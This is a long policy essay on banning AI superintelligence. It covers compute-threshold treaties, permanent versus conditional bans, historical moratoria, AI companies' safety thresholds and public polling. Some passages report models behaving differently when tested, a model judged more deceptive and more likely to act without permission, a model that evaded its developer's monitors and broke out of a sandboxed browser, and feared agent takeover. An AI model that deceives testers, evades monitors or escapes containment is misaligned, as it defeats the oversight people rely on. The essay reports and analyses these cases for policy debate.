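No government is ready to sign such an agreement, so the draft includes a possible route to it. Scher and colleagues call this route a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips. In the second stage, they would set up secure communication channels and warn each other before large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate the limits and test ways to check them. The full agreement would take effect only in the fourth stage. The last two stages concern making superintelligence safe and eventually building it.

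An agreed threshold would at first require advance notice from anyone planning to exceed it, and only later become a ban. That would give officials time to get used to measuring computing power before much depended on their measurements. But negotiations take years, and at the rates in the table above, even two years could make the original threshold ten times too high.

If the threshold needed to change quickly, the head of the technical body could change it alone for 30 days. After that the change would lapse unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could block approval. Each government could suspect that the other wanted a new limit because it suited its own companies.

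### A number that guards a word

In Article I, the agreement's main promise, countries agree not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. The promise doesn't mention computing operations. Article II defines superintelligence by its power, as an AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", whereas the paper's introduction defines it by cleverness.

Nobody could safely test a model against the treaty definition, so under the draft, work that breaks the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Inspectors would only have to measure computing power, as nuclear inspectors measure plutonium.

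The presumption could make a count of computing power grounds for an attack. The draft allows countries, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb the hardware of anyone they credibly believe to be working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement. A government could in principle do this over a training run no larger than the one that produced DeepSeek-V3, which people used for ordinary work without disaster. The government might be right to argue that better methods had made a run of that size more dangerous, but it would find it hard to persuade a foreign public that the evidence justified an air strike.

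### Disgust at a number

People sometimes feel strongly about somebody who has exceeded a numerical limit. Drivers over the alcohol limit, for example, can lose friends as well as their licences. But people condemn the drunk driving itself, and the police use the limit only to decide whom to charge. In 2014 Scotland cut its limit from 80 to 50 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, while England kept the higher one. Driving with a level of 60 became a crime only in Scotland, but this didn't make drunk driving any more acceptable to people in England.

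A compute limit could borrow its force in the same way, but the connection would be weaker. Most people have seen what alcohol does to someone, and many know of a drunk-driving crash. A given amount of alcohol affects drivers much as it did fifty years ago. Nobody has seen a catastrophe caused by 10^24 operations, and what that many operations can produce changes every year. Aguirre tries to make the figure vivid by comparing it to the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium, which is about 10^24. The comparison is memorable, but it frightens only people who already know what uranium can do.

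Scher and colleagues seem to sense this. In a footnote, they suggest that governments might extend the idea of crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence at everyone else's expense. They don't propose the same label for someone who merely exceeds the limit. They also expect most researchers to want to stay law-abiding and employed, so they think pushing dangerous research outside accepted social norms would help.

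A compute limit could still help a taboo indirectly, by giving inspectors a reason to visit a site. Under the draft, a country has 24 hours to let them into a suspected site once the Executive Council has called for an inspection. If it refuses, everyone can see that, and people don't need to understand training compute to suspect that the country is hiding something. But this works only after governments have agreed to the limit and to the inspections. Until then, a company that trains a model with 10^26 operations has no reason to hide it and may well advertise the figure.

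## Should the ban be permanent or last until safety is shown?

Governments could ban superintelligence forever, or only until somebody shows how to build it safely. A permanent ban would forbid anyone from building a system above a stated level of ability, whatever safety evidence they offered. A conditional ban would end once stated conditions were met. Both would forbid the same systems on the day they took effect, so people could support one while thinking they were supporting the other.

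The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a conditional prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". The word "before" makes these minimum conditions, so governments could keep the ban even after both were met.

The signatories interpret the sentence in different ways. Hardin quotes Stuart Russell, who calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, nobody can ever meet the first condition, so the ban is permanent.

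### Who would decide

The Statement doesn't name anyone to judge whether the conditions hold. "Broad scientific consensus" could be measured by a survey of AI researchers or by a report from an official body, such as the United Nations' scientific panel. The results might differ, particularly if many of the researchers worked for companies that wanted to go ahead. The scientists would also have to agree that developers *will* build superintelligence safely, which means vouching for the companies' managers as well as their methods.

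Public buy-in is no easier to establish. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published alongside the Statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", although some of the 95% may have only wanted more rules or had no opinion. A company could be just as selective in favour of development by asking people whether they want AI to cure cancer. An American poll also doesn't show what people in India or Brazil would accept.

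A single government could therefore declare both conditions met, citing its own academy of sciences and a vote in its parliament. This would be a poor reading of "broad", but nobody would have the authority to overrule it. Other governments would have to show that the academy was wrong, which is much harder than showing that the country had built a forbidden system. A treaty could name a judge and a voting rule, but governments would first have to agree on them.

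### Permanent until repealed

The American bill, S. 5493, would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. Sanders and Casar would end the pause once a new federal body is "up and running" and has established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. These conditions don't require anyone to show that AI is safe. A president who disliked the pause could staff the body quickly and have it write lenient rules.

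Sanders set a different condition for ending the ban in an earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in March. It would halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes a law that "expressly terminates" the moratorium, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Anybody could check whether a law did this, but Congress could pass one for any reason.

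No Congress can bind the next one, so a later majority could repeal even a permanent ban. The two kinds of ban differ mostly in what they lead people to expect. A temporary ban gives investors a reason to keep funding a superintelligence company until the ban ends, while a permanent ban would make that a worse bet.

### The case for conditions

Conditional wording attracts people who could never agree on a permanent ban. The Statement's signatories include Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. The AI Safety Newsletter called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Bengio, who also signed, speaks of how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he evidently doesn't rule out reaching it.

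In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a Labour peer, wants a moratorium "for the foreseeable future", which avoids choosing between a permanent ban and a list of conditions. Hunt also recalls that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in.

A conditional ban also fits the reason for having one, which is that superintelligence could be dangerous. If researchers found a way to make it safe, people would die under a permanent ban whom the technology could have saved, and the ban's supporters could no longer cite the danger to justify those deaths. Some would still object to handing human decisions to machines, but fewer people have endorsed that separate argument.

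A ban that lasts until safety is shown could also improve safety research. A company that spends heavily on safety today may fall behind a rival that doesn't. If nobody could build superintelligence until someone had solved the safety problem, companies could get ahead by solving it. Under a permanent ban, they would have much less reason to try. This incentive only works if companies can't pass the safety test more easily in other ways, such as by lobbying the people who set it.

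### Who writes the test

The main objection to "not yet" is that it keeps superintelligence a respectable goal. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* rejected the idea that society could or should stop AGI forever. More recently, the company has accepted conditions close to the Statement's. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes its view that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", with the decision depending on human control and "informed democratic choices". OpenAI can hold this view and still hire people to work towards superintelligence, because their work prepares for the day when the conditions are met.

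In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Altman wrote that these limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The company also says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

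OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, says that Pachocki acknowledges this problem and admits that perplexity misses what a model gains by reasoning step by step. OpenAI has published its own scores, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from internal code.

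Developers may soon write tests together. Zvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027. Excluding these companies would be foolish because they know their models best, but they also have the most to gain from a test they can pass. Zvi welcomes the plan, though in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he worries that companies could game even a compulsory risk report. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another that it treats as the real one.

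### Putting a price on a life

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied what happens when people bargain over something others hold sacred. He used the term "taboo trade-off" for exchanging a sacred thing for an ordinary one, such as a life for money, and "tragic trade-off" for a choice between two sacred things.

In an experiment that Tetlock and four colleagues reported in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), students read about a hospital administrator who could pay for a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy called Johnny. In one version, saving Johnny would use $1 million the hospital needed for other things. In another, it would mean letting a second sick child die. The researchers also varied which option the administrator chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

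Students thought better of the decision-maker if he had agonised over a choice between two children, but they thought less of him if he had deliberated for a long time between Johnny and the money, even if he saved Johnny. They objected to his weighing a child's life against a budget at all.

A taboo in Tetlock's sense therefore discourages the deliberation that a conditional ban requires. In the November post that NDTV Profit reproduces, Altman wrote that society would soon face the question of how far beyond human intelligence to let AI go. Asking this is responsible under a conditional ban, but if building superintelligence were taboo, it would sound more like the administrator asking how much Johnny was worth.

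Tetlock also found that many students who objected to a market in human organs softened their opposition when they heard that it was the only way to save certain patients, and that poor people would get help and protection. The sale then seemed to trade lives for lives rather than for money. Supporters of superintelligence can likewise argue that it would save lives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A permanent ban would face this argument too, but unlike a ban that lasts until safety is shown, it wouldn't set up an official process for hearing it.

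These were students reading short stories, so their reactions don't tell us what would restrain a government. There is also a good defense of conditional bans: meeting a condition doesn't always mean trading away a taboo. Cutting a person open without consent is abhorrent, but surgeons don't break that taboo when they operate with consent, because consent makes it a different act. Campaigners could likewise try to make it taboo to build a superintelligence *that nobody has shown to be safe*, and that taboo would never need lifting. It would work only if people could tell whether safety had been shown, which would be much harder than checking a patient's consent because it would mean consulting the world's scientists and public.

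### Gene splicing and whaling

Two famous moratoria began as pauses and ended very differently. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and about inserting DNA from viruses that cause cancer in animals. Researchers seem to have complied.

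The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions matched to the risk. These included sealed laboratories and bacteria weakened so that they would die outside the lab. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as evidence of safety accumulated. In one study, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria. The risk of infection was far lower than from the virus itself.

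The public had little say at Asilomar. But in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents, none of them specialists in the field, heard evidence. The panel recommended letting the work proceed with extra precautions, and the council agreed in early 1977. This process is one way to get the public's agreement, although it covered only one city.

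In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero from the 1985–86 season, and promised to review the decision by 1990 using the best scientific advice. Its scientists then developed a cautious method for calculating how many whales hunters could safely take. When the Commission declined to adopt the method in 1993, the chairman of the scientific committee resigned. The Commission accepted it a year later but has never used it to allow a commercial hunt, and the moratorium is still in force.

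The voting rule explains much of this. Raising the whaling catch limits takes a three-quarters majority, so the moratorium stayed in force in 2006 even after members voted 33 to 32 to declare it no longer necessary. The DNA pause was voluntary, so it would have ended once scientists stopped observing it, even without a vote.

The outcome also depended on who was judging. The scientists at Asilomar wanted to get back to work, and they could test the danger on a small scale. Most governments on the Whaling Commission had no whalers to please, and many of their voters had come to think that killing whales was wrong regardless of how many there were. For these governments, a pause to protect stocks had become something like a taboo, and they no longer cared whether whales could be hunted without endangering the stocks.

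A conditional ban can become permanent if it is difficult to lift and most of the people who decide have nothing to gain from lifting it. This is less likely with superintelligence, because nearly every government can imagine gaining from it, and the experts are in much the same position as the scientists at Asilomar. The whaling countries also felt that they had passed the test for lifting their ban and that their opponents then changed it. Norway hunts whales under a formal objection, and Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019. Whales can survive a few countries ignoring the ban, but if campaigners are right about superintelligence, one country ignoring a ban could be enough to cause the disaster they fear.

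### Can anyone show safety in advance?

Other dangerous industries use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The operator starts with a main claim, such as "this oil platform is safe to run", breaks it into smaller claims about hazards and protections such as fires and escape routes, and gives evidence for each. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. A regulator can reject the argument, so the operator carries the burden of proof.

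On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed something similar for AI. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and investigations of misbehaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

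Zvi thought that fully implementing the proposal would put developers "miles ahead" of where they were, though perhaps still not far enough. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases internally by November. Its own advisory group may review the resulting decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so the same organisation both makes the safety case and judges it.

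A bad safety case can be worse than none if it reassures people. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's recent safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe.

The usual arguments that an AI system is safe are harder to make for a superintelligence. A developer can argue that a weak model is unable to do serious harm, but a superintelligence would be able to almost by definition. The developer can also argue that safeguards would stop a system that misbehaved, but this is less convincing the more the system surpasses the people and programs guarding it. A third argument is that the system wouldn't misbehave even if it could. That requires knowing what the system would do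 in untested situations, and some models already act differently when they detect a test.

Engineers can make a good case that a bridge will be safe before they build it because they understand steel and gravity. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. OpenAI had already trained GPT-6.1 Astra when its tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission. OpenAI withheld the model from the public because of those results, but the tests came too late to prevent its creation.

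Developers could instead proceed in small steps and use each model as evidence about the next, much as biologists did with recombinant DNA. That might work if dangerous tendencies appear in weaker models first and people can recover from a mistake at any step, but neither is certain. A ban that accepted this kind of evidence would let companies keep building more capable models. Requiring a proper theory first might make the ban last for decades.

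### Pacing or prohibition

Amodei's proposal for "pacing" AI takes the step-by-step approach. He wants outside evaluators working inside AI companies, shared standards and limits on the rate of progress among democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. He says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Altman agreed the industry needed to pace itself, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

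Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the risks from the weak models of the time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two of safety research before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. He also fears that a misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, so the extra time would have to come soon.

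Miotti replied that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat", and that governments must prohibit superintelligence worldwide. He would start with agreements between individual countries and use the supply of chips to put pressure on others. His proposal is milder than pacing in one respect, because it would let companies develop other AI as fast as they liked.

Miotti's "nothing" is too strong if Amodei is right about what researchers could do with the time. If two extra years cut the chance of disaster from 20% to 10%, they would be well worth having. Miotti's claim is more plausible if nobody can learn to control a superintelligence in that time, since the companies would then reach the same disaster slightly later. They disagree mostly about how hard the safety problem is. Miotti also cites the Statement as support for an international ban, although the Statement's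 conditions leave open building superintelligence one day.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to develop powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". He still asked for laws on risk assessment, testing, evaluators and pacing, along with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

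Zvi objected that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe development is possible, or why Anthropic would notice in time if it weren't. He also wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that covered every relevant country and company. If he would, his dispute with campaigners would be largely about enforcement. Otherwise, he would be accepting some risk for the benefits even when nobody was racing him.

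Amodei and the Statement's signatories also place the burden of proof differently. Amodei would keep building unless his company concluded that safe development was impossible, while the signatories would have everyone wait until scientists broadly agreed that it was possible. Anthropic could therefore keep building under Amodei's rule while experts remain divided, but the signatories' rule would bar everyone from building superintelligence during that time.

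## What has happened when a stated line was reached?

Nobody can yet test Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe development was impossible. But since 2023, AI companies and their critics have put several other lines in writing, and developers have reached some of them.

### "More powerful than GPT-4"

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". More than 31,000 people have signed it. The letter said "That point is now" in response to OpenAI's earlier statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems.

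No major lab announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't "for some time", though it was still building on GPT-4. In May, within the six months, Google announced that it was training a new model, Gemini. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, had founded an AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter.

Google may have been crossing the line publicly, but nobody knew yet how powerful Gemini would be. In December 2023 Google said that its largest version had scored 90.0% on a popular test of knowledge, against 86.4% for GPT-4, but Google had let Gemini work through each question 32 times. When both models got five worked examples instead, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and Gemini 83.7%. In March 2024, about a year after the letter, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in a ranking based on users' blind votes. The press covered this as a change of leader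 in the ranking.

The companies had never agreed to the letter, so they broke no promise by ignoring it. The episode is better evidence about the letter's wording. "More powerful than GPT-4" sounded precise in March 2023, but it did not identify a particular day on which critics could object.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined levels of dangerous ability and the protections each one required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

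Anthropic first had to act on the policy in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. It released the model with the next level of protections, as it had said it would. But eight days earlier, version 2.2 of the policy had taken effect, which made the commitment slightly easier to meet by narrowing the range of thefts by insiders that the company's security had to withstand.

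Anthropic then dropped the pledge to pause in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a "binary trigger", under which Anthropic would stop training at a given threshold unless it could be certain of safety. The new policy allows more flexible responses, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over competitors. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

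As far as outsiders could tell, Anthropic changed its old rule before reaching a point where the rule required it to stop, so nobody could see whether the company would have followed it. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every AI company's safety promises worthless. Damage to its business is harder to find, and Zvi noted that Anthropic was due to list on the stock market in November.

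Anthropic still uses thresholds. Its system cards, the safety reports published with its models, separate two levels of weapons ability. CB-1 concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones that could do far more damage. In June 2026 Anthropic said Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could give significant help to well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. A member of the public might reasonably think such a model had already crossed a line. Specialists have to judge where one level ends and the next begins, and in this case they worked for Anthropic.

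### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI published its own rules in December 2023 and called them "a living document" in the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). A revised version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of dangerous ability. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two descriptions:

- Without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems".
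- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets.

The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what those were.

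In August 2026 OpenAI had to decide whether Astra had reached a stated line. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some of the flaws in training. So OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws, and while taking it Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

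| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Astra might be Critical | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold and promised to revise the framework |
| 28 August | New safety requirements were in place | Restarted the large run |
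| 1 September | Astra was Critical, and its safeguards were sufficient for release | Limited advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers |
| 3 September | | Released Astra |

OpenAI never announced a complete halt. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company "continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls" after the two-week pause. The same post contained both of the 1 September findings. Officially, Astra became Critical when its safeguards were already good enough, so the rule requiring a halt never applied.

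OpenAI can reply that the rule required a halt only until it had specified suitable safeguards, and that it spent August putting them in place. On this reading it kept its word, although it also judged whether its own safeguards met the standard. It did less well on its 2025 statement that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the document on 18 August, eleven days after it first suspected that Astra had reached that level.

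The threshold did slow OpenAI's work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as running it. Some of this would have happened anyway, because the breach at Hugging Face had already forced the company to tighten its security. But OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause of 7 August directly to Astra's test results.

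The released model, GPT-6 Astra, was safer in some ways than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests it refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for Sol. But the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also discloses that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to try. A rule that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk can allow the release of a model with a known weakness of this kind.

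Unlike a taboo, a company threshold sets out which precautions the developer should take. Reaching it doesn't mean that building the model was wrong, so OpenAI had no reason to be ashamed of reaching the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduces Astra as "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed", and in the next sentence as its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. O'Neill's warning about prestige applies here, because a customer who wants a powerful model may take the Critical rating as more evidence that Astra is capable.

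### A model withheld

OpenAI showed more restraint in late September, when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was too ready to act without permission. Astra's release had slipped by weeks, but GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public. A rival with a comparable model could have taken OpenAI's customers.

The restraint applied to only one model, and by mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. If the newer model fixed the problem, its release is how a conditional rule should work. But OpenAI ran the tests and decided what counted as passing, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it fixed the problem or judged the new model more leniently.

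### The red line in Syria

In August 2012, during Syria's civil war, President Barack Obama warned the Syrian government that a red line for the United States would be seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". This line depended on the amount, though people remember it as clear, whereas the taboo on chemical weapons forbids any use. In June 2013 the American government concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin several times on a small scale, killing 100 to 150 people. It promised the rebels more help but did not attack.

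On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The American government counted 1,429 dead, though other estimates were much lower. British MPs voted 285 to 272 against military action. Obama asked Congress to authorise it, but Congress never voted on the request. On 14 September, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals left the country or were destroyed.

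Critics say Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president, learned from this that he could survive crossing the line. His forces went on to use chlorine, and in April 2017 they used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun, killing more than 80 people. Evidently he had not given up all his chemical weapons. This time the United States fired 59 missiles at a Syrian air base within three days, but investigators blamed Assad's government for another chemical attack, at Douma, a year later.

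Obama's defenders reply that air strikes could not have destroyed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and that the threat of strikes helped to get the chemicals removed. Obama argued, "I didn't set a red line. The world set a red line." That was partly an excuse, but the dispute often confuses a president's threat with the taboo behind it, and the threat can lose credibility while the taboo survives. Assad's government never claimed a right to use sarin, and other armies did not start acquiring it. The taboo failed to protect Syrians, and the weak response probably made later attacks there more likely, but there is less evidence that the response weakened the taboo elsewhere.

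### Repairing a nuclear taboo

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so arguments about how to repair the taboo against using them are speculative. Suppose one country uses a small nuclear weapon and another replies with its own. The reply might restore deterrence by showing everybody that nuclear use brings nuclear punishment. But it would also confirm that these weapons are a legitimate tool of policy, which the taboo denies. On this argument, governments that want to restore the taboo must punish the offender with diplomatic isolation, economic sanctions and conventional force instead.

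Some defence specialists disagree. If the first user gained something and suffered only sanctions, other governments might conclude that using the bomb is worthwhile. Countries that rely on American nuclear protection might decide to build their own bombs.

Threatening to reply in kind may support a taboo, but the history of gas warfare suggests that carrying out the threat does not. An 1899 declaration banned projectiles designed to spread poison gas. When Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, it pointed out that the gas had come from cylinders rather than projectiles. Britain replied with chlorine at Loos that September, but this did not restore the norm, and gas became a routine weapon for the rest of the war. Many countries that joined the 1925 ban on using gas reserved the right to retaliate with it, and the fear of retaliation probably helped to keep gas off Europe's battlefields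 in the Second World War.

Some AI companies' policies allow them to respond in kind when a rival crosses a line. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It may do so only if it admits the change, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's reasoning about competitors who are "blazing ahead" is similar. These policies may be sensible for a company that can't restrain anyone else, but they would fail to enforce a taboo, because the first company to cross the line would release the others from it. A government that responded to a foreign superintelligence project by starting its own would undermine the taboo in the same way. MIRI's draft treaty avoids this problem by having governments act against the offender's hardware.

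### Denial and defence

The speed of the response matters because each observer waits to see what the others do. After Ghouta, other governments learned within days from the vote in London that a joint attack was unlikely, but the convention's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. According to the theory of common knowledge, a late punishment still hurts the offender, but the delay leaves everyone else unsure for years whether the rule has any support.

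A violator's own statements also affect the taboo. By denying that it had used sarin, the Syrian government conceded that using it would have been wrong. The World Court reasoned similarly in a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, holding that a state that defends its conduct by appealing to an exception helps to "confirm rather than to weaken the rule". But Syria's denial also made a shared response harder to organise, because Russia backed Syria's version of events and used its veto to end the international investigation into who was responsible.

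An offender who admits the act and argues that the rule itself is unreasonable does more harm to a norm, because others can adopt the argument. Dulles tried this when he called the line around nuclear weapons a false distinction. Anthropic's defence of version 3.0 was milder, since the company still thinks the dangers are real and wants governments to act on them. It was also more honest than quietly breaking the promise. But every company in the industry can use the reason Anthropic gave, which was that one company can't hold back while others go ahead.

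## Are the public and governments settling on one line?

When Schelling asked people where they would meet someone in New York, many named Grand Central Station without being given a list. If AI had a line that obvious, people who had never discussed it would name the same one. Pollsters rarely ask people to name a line. They usually describe one and ask whether people support it, which shows how many would accept it but not how many would have thought of it. Politicians and campaigners choose their own words, so their statements come closer to Schelling's test.

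### Polls with and without the word

Campaigners commissioned the early polls. In January 2025 YouGov asked British adults, on behalf of ControlAI, about outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI. That autumn the Future of Life Institute asked Americans about superintelligence, in a question that included a condition of scientific agreement. Hardin reports that 73% of them also wanted robust regulation of AI, so regulation, the milder proposal, was more popular.

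More polls followed in September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and the announcement of the American bill. Data for Progress, a progressive firm, asked about the bill's pause and ban together, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked about "superintelligent AI", which it defined as AI that outperforms people at almost any task, from scientific research to planning and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports the results.

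Other pollsters asked about AI more generally. Public First surveyed Americans for Politico about pausing AI development, as The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options for what AI companies should do about the pace of development.

| Poll | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% in favour |
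| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | No superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable | 64% agreed |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely US voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% in favour, 25% against |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered US voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% opposed |
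| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Pausing AI development | 48% for a pause, 31% for continuing |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | US adults | The pace of developing powerful AI | 30% would stop until someone can evaluate its safety, 47% would slow down |

Opposition is stronger when pollsters ask about superintelligence by name. About six in ten people or more reject it, while about half would pause AI development in general and fewer than a third would stop work on powerful AI. All four 2026 polls seem to have taken place within about a month, so a change in public mood is unlikely to explain the gap.

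The format of the questions might explain some of it, though. Quinnipiac offered slowing down as an alternative to stopping, and many people chose it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a similar result from a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, in which Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Someone with that view might easily say yes to a ban if a pollster offered nothing in between. Data for Progress also combined two proposals, so a respondent who liked only the pause couldn't say so. A pollster could isolate the effect of the word "superintelligence" by using it in the question for half the sample and replacing it with "advanced AI" for the other half.

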